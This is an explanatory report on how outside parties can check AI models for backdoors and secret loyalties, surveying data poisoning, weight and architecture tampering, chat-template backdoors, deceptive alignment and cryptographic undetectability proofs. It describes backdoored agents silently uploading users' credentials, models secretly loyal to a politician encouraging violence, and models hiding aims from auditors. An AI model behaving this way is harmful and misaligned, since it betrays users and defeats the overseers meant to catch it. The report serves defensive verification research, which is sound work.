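# Verifying the motivations of an AI system built by another party when it may contain backdoors

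## The problem of checking an AI system that someone else designed

Verifying an AI system's motivations means finding out what it is disposed to do, including in situations it has not yet encountered. Companies find this difficult even with their own systems. It is harder for an outsider, who did not watch the system being developed, may have only limited access to it, and has to allow for the possibility that its maker deliberately hid something in it.

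The developer designs and trains the system and makes claims about it. The verifier is an outside party that checks those claims and does not trust the developer. Either may be a company, a public agency or a state, and the verifier's options depend a good deal on which of these each one is.

### Three cases

The first case is a government agency that buys a model, the trained core of an AI system. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), cites a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. The US National Security Agency and its partners list hidden backdoors among the risks of sourcing a model, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks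 in new cybersecurity guidance*. An agency has the bargaining power to demand inspection rights before it signs a contract. But if the seller runs the model on its own servers, the agency only sends and receives text, and without further guarantees it cannot be sure that the model it tested last month is the one it is using today.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numerical values, learned during training, that effectively make up the model (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a recent example of such an "open-weight" model. A company that downloads one from a foreign laboratory can run it, alter it and inspect every weight, but it has no contract with the developer and nobody to question. It usually also lacks the training data and code, which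 developers of open-weight models seldom release (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

The company may not know whose model it has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months examining how American firms use Chinese models, with document requests and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Their chairmen observe that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. They argue that these altered copies are far harder to trace than Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairmen are campaigning for American alternatives, which may bias their account, but their point about tracing holds regardless.

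The last case, still hypothetical, is two states checking each other's AI systems under an agreement. Hall reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI safety at a meeting that week. If such talks ever produced limits on what either side's systems may do, each state would be both developer and verifier. Each would want deep access to the other's models but would be reluctant to grant the same access to its own, because the weights and training methods are valuable secrets. A state also has more money, staff and patience for concealment than most companies do.

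### How much depends on foreign models

The most current usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models. It counts tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025. Seven of the ten open-weight developers with the most traffic are Chinese, and those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study. US companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, triple the share in mid-January, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese financial outlet's chart of the platform's data.

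OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* lists what its data leave out: developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that firms run on their own machines. Token counts also favor cheap models, and closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of customer spending on OpenRouter. On the other hand, leaving out firms' own machines excludes the company in the second case above, which downloads the weights and doesn't use a marketplace afterward.

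*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. Download counts can overstate use, because automated software pipelines download the same model repeatedly, or understate it, because a large firm may download a model once and serve millions of people. The report's count of derivatives, which are models made by training a published model further, may be more telling for a verifier, because anyone who relies on a derivative also relies on the original model's training, even if the product has a different name. Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

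Governments also adapt open-weight models, partly for independence. Hugging Face (2026) notes that open weights let public institutions adapt a model to local data under national law and run it on domestic hardware. These institutions no longer rely on a foreign company's servers, but they still depend on how a foreign company trained the model.

### Training, weights and access

Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. Training starts with a large network of more or less arbitrary numbers. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Later rounds reward answers that people or other models rate highly. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds to any input.

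A verifier with black-box access, such as an agency that rents a hosted model, can only send inputs and read outputs. A verifier with white-box access, such as a company that has downloaded the model, can also inspect the weights and the internal activity they produce while the model works on an input. Even full white-box access may not include any records of the training (the data, the code, and copies of the model saved along the way).

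White-box access is often less useful for finding a backdoor in an AI model than in ordinary software. Ordinary source code is a set of explicit instructions, so if a programmer has added a rule that lets in anyone who types a certain password, a patient reader or a scanning tool can find it. An AI model's source code is also readable, but it contains little beyond instructions for multiplying and adding the weights. The model's behaviour depends mainly on the weights themselves, which are numbers with no names, comments or specification to check them against. A rule about a password would be spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to many other behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas behaviour introduced through corrupted training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. Researchers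 have had partial success in reverse-engineering trained networks, but nobody can read through a large model the way an auditor reads a program.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition known to whoever planted it. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload. The trigger may be a secret phrase or a kind of situation. For example, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that introduces exploitable bugs only when it encounters naming styles peculiar to US federal contractors, and a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, then fails to engage.

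Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an exact definition for the simplest kind of model, one that answers each input with 0 or 1. Let *f* be the original model, *f\** the altered one, *x\** the trigger, and *D* the distribution from which inputs come. The alteration counts as a valid backdoor if

P(*f\**(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε for *x* drawn from *D*, but *f\**(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x\**).

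The two models disagree on the trigger and on at most a tiny fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The same idea applies to models that write text, but "disagree" would have to mean that their outputs differ in a way that matters.

Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor that rarely fires. If the backdoor fires on a fraction ε of inputs, then *n* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a billion, a million tests will miss the backdoor 99.9% of the time, and a verifier would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If the trigger is a password of ten lower-case letters, ε would be even smaller, since there are about 141 trillion such strings.

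The verifier also faces two less obvious difficulties. First, the fraction ε depends on *D*, and the verifier's test inputs may not resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. For example, signs of a federal contractor are rare in a general coding test but appear constantly when a federal contractor uses the model. Second, the definition compares two models, but the verifier has no honest version of the model to compare against. It has only the developer's description of how the model should behave, which is bound to be vaguer than a second model would be.

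### Three claims

A developer, or a verifier writing a report, may make any of three claims about a model. These claims are easy to confuse but need very different evidence.

- **The model behaved well in the tests.** This is a statement about a finite list of inputs. A log of the tests establishes it, provided that the tested model is the one in use.
- **The model contains no hidden trigger.** This is a statement about every possible input, including the ones that nobody thought of. No list of passed tests implies it.
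- **The model pursues its stated goals in every situation.** This rules out hidden triggers, and it also rules out bad aims that need no trigger at all.

A model with no hidden trigger can still do badly in tests if its faults are visible. In practice, though, people claim that a model has no trigger after it has passed the tests, so their claim adds to the test result.

Much official testing does not address any of the three. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI security jointly tested a Chinese open-weight model, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on tasks such as building a working attack from a known software flaw. Such tests measure what a model can do when asked. A government needs to know that, but a model could have a backdoor whatever its score. The House committees found that the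 behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

The claim about goals covers more than the claim about triggers, as a model with a consistent political slant shows. Such a model has no trigger, because it tilts its answers whenever the subject comes up, but if its developer advertises it as neutral, it is not pursuing its stated goal. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the least worrying form of subversion, since evaluators can expose it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. Equally general aims are harder to detect when the model acts on them only if doing so is useful or safe. One example is a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

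The claim about goals is also imprecise in a way that more evidence cannot fix, because developers state goals in ordinary language, which does not cover every situation. A model told to be helpful and avoid harm will meet cases where reasonable people disagree about what that requires. A verifier can instead look for departures that no fair reading of the stated goals would permit, which is a more modest target than perfect faithfulness.

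### What "motivation" can mean for a model

A motivation, in the sense a verifier can use, is a disposition that shows across situations, and it need not involve feelings or consciousness. Imagine an assistant that helps an agency with purchasing and one day recommends a certain supplier. That single recommendation reveals nothing about its motivations. But suppose it recommends the same supplier for different products, in different languages and at different prices, even when the supplier's offer is plainly worse, and changes its reasons to suit each occasion. At some point, the assumption that it aims to favour this supplier predicts its next recommendation better than any list of separate habits, and that predictive success justifies talk of an aim. At the other extreme, a coding model might insert one particular flaw when its input contains one particular phrase, and calling that behaviour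 a motivation adds little.

We can only infer a disposition from evidence, just as we can tell that a glass is brittle only by breaking it or by knowing something about glass. We can look for that evidence in three places.

Behaviour is the most accessible evidence of a model's aims, but different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that is disposed to help and a model that helps only when the setting looks like a test will give the same answers in every setting that looks like a test. Asking the model about its aims does not solve this problem, because training shaped that answer too.

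A model that helps only when tested must somehow register that it is being tested, while a model that always helps need not, so their internal workings might distinguish them. But a verifier would have to find that processing among billions of numbers and interpret it correctly. Training history shows which behaviour the developer rewarded and on what data, but it cannot show with certainty what the model learned. If the developer is under suspicion, the records also come from the party being checked. Behaviour, internal workings and training history fail as evidence for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a large amount of any one kind.

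### Planted aims and accidental ones

A model can acquire a hidden aim without anyone intending it. The possibility researchers discuss most is deceptive alignment, in which an advanced system learns to cooperate when subtle cues indicate that it is in training, and stops cooperating when the cues are missing. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), a talk on work with Christiano and colleagues, explains why ordinary training leaves room for this. Current methods are good at improving a model's average performance on the kind of input it trains on, but they give no real guarantee about the worst case or unfamiliar inputs.

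Hilton proposes using a planted backdoor as a stand-in for this accident. In both cases, the model closely resembles the intended one on ordinary inputs but departs from it on rare ones. Christiano and colleagues match each element of one case to its counterpart in the other.

| Symbol | Planted backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | the usual inputs | the training distribution |
| *f* | the original model | a fully cooperative model |
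| *f\** | the backdoored model | the deceptively aligned model |
| *x\** | the trigger | an input on which the model does not cooperate |

The analogy is appealing because assuming an attacker means assuming the worst case about the training process. A defence that works against someone trying to beat it should also work against a problem that arises by accident.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this expectation is only partly sound. In their formal game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker needs a strategy that works for whichever trigger comes up. In deceptive alignment, the uncooperative behaviour has to arise from the model's architecture and training data, and the inputs that set it off need not be random. A defence that exploits the random choice of trigger may therefore fail against deceptive alignment that arises by accident. They are also wary of defences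 that rely on learning, such as training fresh models on the suspect model's answers, because a similar learning process would have produced the accidental aim. They expect more from methods that detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, though they say examples are lacking.

For a verifier, the largest practical difference between a planted aim and an accidental one is that someone put the planted aim there deliberately. That person may know the verifier's methods, can try published tests on the model before releasing it, and can supply misleading records. A developer who means no harm may also make a particular test less reliable by repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes. But a person who plants a backdoor wants something from it, so the payload has to be worth having and the trigger has to be something the planter can bring about or count on. The verifier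 can therefore look first at the uses of the model that would be worth compromising. An accidental aim has no planter whose purposes could narrow the search.

A verifier needs the developer's cooperation most when examining how the model was trained. Christiano and colleagues proved that an attacker can defeat any defender with realistic limits on computing time, but their construction depends on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could detect the trigger. Hilton concludes that it may be productive to study the training data, and the model during training, to see a backdoor being inserted. A developer worried about accidents in its own model can do this because it has access to the whole training process, but a company that has downloaded foreign weights usually can't. An agency can try to require such access in its contract. A rival state would receive only the records the other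 side chose to hand over, and would have to check those as well as the model.

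## Where hidden behaviour can enter a model, and what forms it takes

A verifier first needs a list of the places where someone could have introduced hidden behaviour and the forms it could take, because a check that works for one place or form can be useless for another.

The possible entry points also depend on who might have planted the hidden behaviour. A dishonest developer controls the whole process and can use any of them, but an honest developer may have shipped a model that someone else tampered with. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. They also worry about company insiders, especially executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They include terrorist groups too, as well as AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors. They leave out ordinary criminals, for whom ransomware and theft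 pay better.

### Entry points

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, sorts attacks by whether they alter the training data, the weights or the architecture. The table below splits training data into two stages, because different people can reach each one, and adds the software and instructions around a deployed model. The second column leaves out the developer.

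| Entry point | Who else could use it | Trace it leaves | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who publishes text on the web | Documents in the training data | Searching the data |
| Later training | Insiders, publishers of public datasets, anyone who retrains and republishes an open model | Training examples, changes from the earlier version of the model | Searching the data, comparing versions, monitoring what the model does |
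| Direct changes to weights | Anyone who can write to the file before delivery | Odd values or a jump in error if the edit is crude, perhaps nothing if it is careful | Comparison with saved copies, checksums |
| Architecture | Anyone who writes or converts the model's code | Extra operations in the network's structure | Inspecting the structure, rebuilding it independently |
| Software that compiles and runs the model | Suppliers of that software or of chips | Different outputs from the same weights | Testing on the exact software that will be in use |
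| Instructions and tools | Anyone who packages or hosts the model | Text in accompanying files, unexpected actions | Reading the files, monitoring actions |

Outsiders can most easily reach pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because developers gather much of its text from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne describe such attacks as "spray and pray" because outsiders cannot control whether a planted document gets past the developer's filters. Later training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to turn the model into an assistant. Poisoning those datasets usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first and prepare examples that pass them. Outsiders can sometimes reach this stage too, because developers commonly train on public collections of worked reasoning. Some of these collections attract more than 10,000 downloads a month, according to *Thought-Transfer* (2026).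 Some developers also train models on users' ratings, which an organised group could manipulate.

Reading the data catches simple attacks, whose triggers appear in plain text. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that beat even unrealistically strong defences that inspect the data. Banerjee and Aarne add that a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. A dataset that looks clean is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour, and an outside verifier often cannot get the dataset.

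Without the data, what a verifier can do depends on its access to the model. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained small open-weight agents, models that act by issuing commands to other software. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agents uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests, and their replies almost never mentioned it. Standard benchmarks did not separate them from honestly trained counterparts, but three other checks did:

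- Anyone running the agent can inspect each command before it executes. This monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands.
- Anyone with the weights can sample the model's answers at a setting that makes them unusually random, which causes the hidden command to leak out on ordinary requests.
- Anyone who also has the training recipe can train an honest version and compare the two sets of weights.

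The monitor's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because every malicious command in the test was the same one.

An attacker who can write to the weights file can insert a backdoor without touching the training data. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) assumes an attacker with write access before release and has a general-purpose language model work out the edits. Banerjee and Aarne give weight tampering a low priority because crude versions are obvious. Weights set to zero remain visible, and random noise causes a jump in the model's error that stands out against saved copies. That reasoning suits a developer checking its own model, but an outside verifier often has no saved copies, and a careful edit need not resemble noise.

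Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned that someone could swap the whole model file for a poisoned one. They recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from the weights. If any weight changes, so does the checksum. A company that downloads a model can compute the checksum itself, but an agency using a hosted model has to rely on the seller's report. In either case, a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the developer released.

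A model's architecture fixes which operations the network performs and in what order. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a branch to the architecture. The branch stays dormant until the trigger arrives, and because it is not stored in the weights, retraining does not remove it. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers wiped an image model's weights and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a conventional one. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a branch.

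It is unclear how often this happens in practice. A commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds across 51,700 models, including some for suspicious branches. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger those branches. Architecture is the part of an AI model most like ordinary software, so white-box access helps more with checking architecture than with checking weights. Many open-weight language models follow a published design, and a company can load the downloaded weights into its own implementation of that design, which excludes any extra operations in the downloaded architecture. Childress and colleagues caution that inspecting the structure finds obvious branches but often misses logic spread across many layers or added later by a compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for a particular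 chip.

The software that runs a model can enable a backdoor even when nobody has tampered with that software. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes a model that behaves well when an auditor runs it without optimisation, but responds to its trigger once the customer switches on a standard speed optimisation. An audit therefore has to use the same software and settings as the final system.

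Hidden behaviour can also sit outside the model. Open-weight models come with a chat template, a file that puts a conversation into the format the model expects, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a malicious template can plant a backdoor without changing the weights. A verifier who examines only the weights would miss it. But a template is short and readable, so it is one of the easiest items on the list to check, at least for a company that has the file. An agency using a hosted model cannot see what instructions the seller adds to its requests.

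### How little poisoned data a simple backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to measure poison this way, which implied that large models were safer, because even 0.1% of their data would be an impractical amount of text for an outsider to plant. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

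The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

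The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in two further tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers further trained an existing assistant to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The result means that searching a small sample of the training data offers little protection. If a verifier draws 1% of the documents at random from the 13-billion-parameter model's training set, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, but the verifier would then have to recognise two or three documents in roughly 2.6 billion tokens. A filter could pick out gibberish more easily than a poisoned document that reads like ordinary prose.

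The result does not show that 250 documents can give a model a complex aim. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can trigger, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats the experiment as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

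In a follow-up that fills part of this gap, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents through a clean process. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's computers as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on only 10.5%. Success rose steeply with model size; the smallest model's rate on the file-path trigger was 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

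However, that 0.1% amounted to about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the weaker trigger. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, that trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. So a backdoor that causes harmful actions and survives later training has so far needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably, though the trend with model size suggests that larger models may be easier targets.

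Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered when they planted their backdoor in later training. Across 161 training runs, no agent learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the agents that learned the behaviour also showed it on ordinary requests, where a verifier could catch it without knowing the trigger.

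These thresholds constrain outsiders and individual insiders, who have to add their poisoned examples without being noticed, but not a dishonest developer, which can use as much poisoned data as it likes.

### From sabotage to loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A sabotaged model may be less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Ordinary performance tests usually reveal this because the loss is general. If the model performs badly only for certain customers, the sabotage is the payload of a backdoor, and general tests will miss it.

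Banerjee and Aarne list three forms of subversion, in rising order of concern: systematic bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, and schemes across many situations for its principal, the actor it secretly serves. They think an attacker might plant such a loyalty in exactly the same way as a basic backdoor, and that the main difference is the model's capability. Poisoned data that would give a weak model only a crude preference might lead a stronger model to act strategically. If they are right, a verifier who has cleared one version of a model should not assume that a more capable successor trained on similar data is also safe.

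This ranking combines two properties that can vary separately. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) places each secret loyalty on two dimensions, and its summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes them. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates, from a single password to every interaction. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do when the loyalty is active, from one fixed output to whatever it judges will help the principal most.

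| Form | What activates it | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | One phrase, date or marker | One action chosen in advance |
| Narrow loyalty | One kind of situation | Favours the principal in one kind of way |
| Password-triggered loyalty | A password | Whatever it judges will serve the principal |
| General loyalty | Its own judgement that it has an opportunity | Whatever it judges will serve the principal |

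Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define the narrow kind as a conditional shift in probability. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the original model's answer to input *x* favours the principal, and *q\**(*x*) the same probability for the altered model. The altered model has a narrow loyalty if

*q\**(*x*) > *q*(*x*) by a measurable margin when the activation condition holds, and *q\**(*x*) ≈ *q*(*x*) otherwise.

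Researchers built models loyal to a particular politician. When there was evidence that a user held extreme views which would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, for example through violence or sabotage. No fixed phrase triggered this behaviour, and the wording of the encouragement could vary. Auditors with black-box access and realistic background knowledge could not tell these models from ordinary ones.

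The example of password-triggered loyalty comes from *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could help someone seize power. The example shows why the two dimensions need separating, since a verifier who found the password would know what triggers the loyalty but not what the model would do next.

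Where a loyalty falls on the two dimensions also determines what evidence a verifier can hope to find. Joe Kwon (2026) points out in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that many detection methods work backwards from a fixed link between an input and an output. A general loyalty has no such link, because the model itself determines when to act. But the model has to represent its principal, treat that principal's interests as special, and weigh opportunities that it then declines. Any of these might leave signs in its internal activity even when its answers are innocent. With a password-triggered loyalty, the signs may appear only when the password is present.

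### How close general loyalties are

Researchers have built fixed-trigger backdoors and narrow loyalties. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds. People who take the threat seriously disagree about how near it is.

Part of the disagreement is about how capable the model would have to be. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, sets three conditions for catastrophic harm: training must produce the loyalty the principal intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be able and positioned to act on it. According to the essay, the first condition is already met or nearly so, the second is the least certain, and the third is likely to be met once AI systems can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought also says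 the catastrophic risk begins when AI matches human experts at AI research. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, sets a lower threshold for passing on a loyalty. The model would need junior-level skill in software engineering, security and machine-learning research, and would have to be able to finish a project unaided and evade oversight.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might gain them soon. Such judgements go out of date quickly, and they concern the worst outcomes, such as a coup. A government agency also has to worry about smaller harms. For example, a model that couldn't train a successor could still bias the purchasing advice it gives the agency for years.

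A second dispute is whether anyone can instil a general aim accurately. Training often teaches more than the trainer intended. In one well-known experiment, models trained on examples of insecure code began endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans. An attacker who wanted a model to subtly favour North Korea's leader might end up with one that praises authoritarian governments everywhere, which testers would notice. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, that of giving a model exactly the goals one wants. If that problem is hard in general, attackers will also struggle to instil the aim they want.

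The essay on secretly loyal AIs replies that planted loyalties have so far behaved as intended, citing Phantom Transfer and the work of Lamerton and Roger. But Phantom Transfer instilled a sentiment, such as fondness for a country, and Lamerton and Roger instilled one kind of response to one kind of user. Neither is much evidence about an aim that has to guide behaviour everywhere. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* comes slightly closer. It reports that further training gave one of Lamerton and Roger's models a wider range of ways to help its principal without making it misfire more often, though the experiment involved only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one principal.

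Kwon expects a general loyalty to need far more poisoned data than a trigger, because the model must learn whose interests to advance, how to recognise an opportunity and when to stay hidden, in situations the attacker cannot foresee. Filters would then have more chances to catch the poisoned data. *Reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization* gives a reason to doubt that so much data is needed. Models already know a great deal about prominent people and states, so an attacker may only need to teach a habit of reasoning about their interests, perhaps with relatively few examples. For now, those examples would be easy to spot because they would state the loyalty in plain language. Nobody has settled how much data a general loyalty needs, and the answer matters most when the suspect is an outsider rather than the developer.

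The same distinction affects how much a verifier can rely on the advantages that defenders are said to have. The essay on secretly loyal AIs argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental bad aims, partly because a company can monitor the instructions its staff give to AI systems and can dismiss or prosecute any culprit it catches. Neither measure helps a verifier who suspects the company itself or a foreign state.

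Other advantages do carry over to an outside verifier. Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces they leave. They can also compare answers from several developers' models, since one principal is unlikely to have compromised them all. However, two products built on the same open-weight model would share its faults. Defenders can also test for loyalty to particular principals. The essay gives about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if company insiders are included. An outside verifier can start with the developer, its leaders and its government. Kwon warns that each test takes a lot of work, because the verifier has to probe many contexts and separate systematic favouritism from noise. A verifier might also impersonate the principal, since a loyal model may need some way to recognise whom it serves. But a competent attacker would have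 trained the model to ignore obvious impostors.

A broad secret loyalty may, for now, be easier to detect than a narrow one. It gives the model reason to act in many situations, so a tester has many chances to notice it, whereas a narrow loyalty has no visible effect in nearly every test. This difference could reconcile Forethought's judgement in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty with Lamerton and Roger's report, four months later, of models that such audits missed. The verifier's advantage with broad loyalties shrinks as models get better at judging when they are being watched.

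## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by inspection

Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical form of inspection can reveal without also solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. These proofs cover methods that haven't been invented yet, whereas experiments can only show that today's methods miss a backdoor. A verifier needs to know which cases the proofs cover in order to tell which searches are hopeless and which are only difficult.

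### Undetectability as a guessing game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors, which amount to a guessing game. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model *h* with an honest procedure, Train. On tails, the referee runs another procedure, Backdoor, which produces a model *h̃* and a secret key. The verifier examines the model it receives and guesses which procedure produced it.

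Let *A* be the verifier's method, and let *A* = 1 stand for the verdict "backdoored". The method's advantage is

|P(*A*(*h*) = 1) − P(*A*(*h̃*) = 1)|.

A verifier with advantage *a* guesses correctly with probability ½ + *a*/2, so blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a method that is always right has an advantage of 1.

Versions of the game differ in whether the verifier has black-box or full white-box access, and in whether its computing time is limited. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every verifier with realistic computing time (at most polynomial in the size of the problem) has a negligible advantage (one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial). It is statistically undetectable if even a verifier with unlimited computing power has an advantage that shrinks towards zero. The usual measure of this is the total variation distance between the two kinds of model,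 which equals the largest advantage any test could achieve.

The rules favour the verifier, which knows the exact honest training procedure and can run it repeatedly to study honest models. A real verifier usually has only the developer's description. If a verifier cannot win this game, it cannot do better with less information. But each result covers only one honest procedure or one class of them, and a backdoor that is hard to detect among models from one procedure may be easier to detect among models from another.

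### A trigger that only the planter can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm then sells this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but it will almost never come across an altered one by chance.

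"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect with black-box access. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse and which most of cryptography depends on.

The argument relies on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but only the holder of the signing key can sign a new message, even if others have seen many signed messages. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature.

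If a tester without the signing key found an input on which the two classifiers disagree, that input would contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can do this, except with negligible probability. A tester that never finds such an input gets the same answers from both classifiers, so it can do no better than chance at guessing which one it is testing.

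This is a much stronger obstacle than the poor odds of random testing, because it also stops testers who choose each input based on earlier answers or use another AI model to direct the search. Even a tester with the full weights cannot find a triggering input.

White-box access does help a verifier determine whether the model contains such a mechanism at all. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model, so a careful verifier might recognise it without being able to activate the backdoor. The check could still be easy to miss. They show that for some signature schemes it fits into a network only four layers deep, which would take up little room in a large model.

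The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that examples of triggered inputs do not help anyone make more. If the bank found a doctored application in its records, it could block that application, but the example would not help it recognise others.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved two white-box results, for much simpler models. One concerns networks that use random Fourier features, which have a single hidden layer between input and output and compute

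*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

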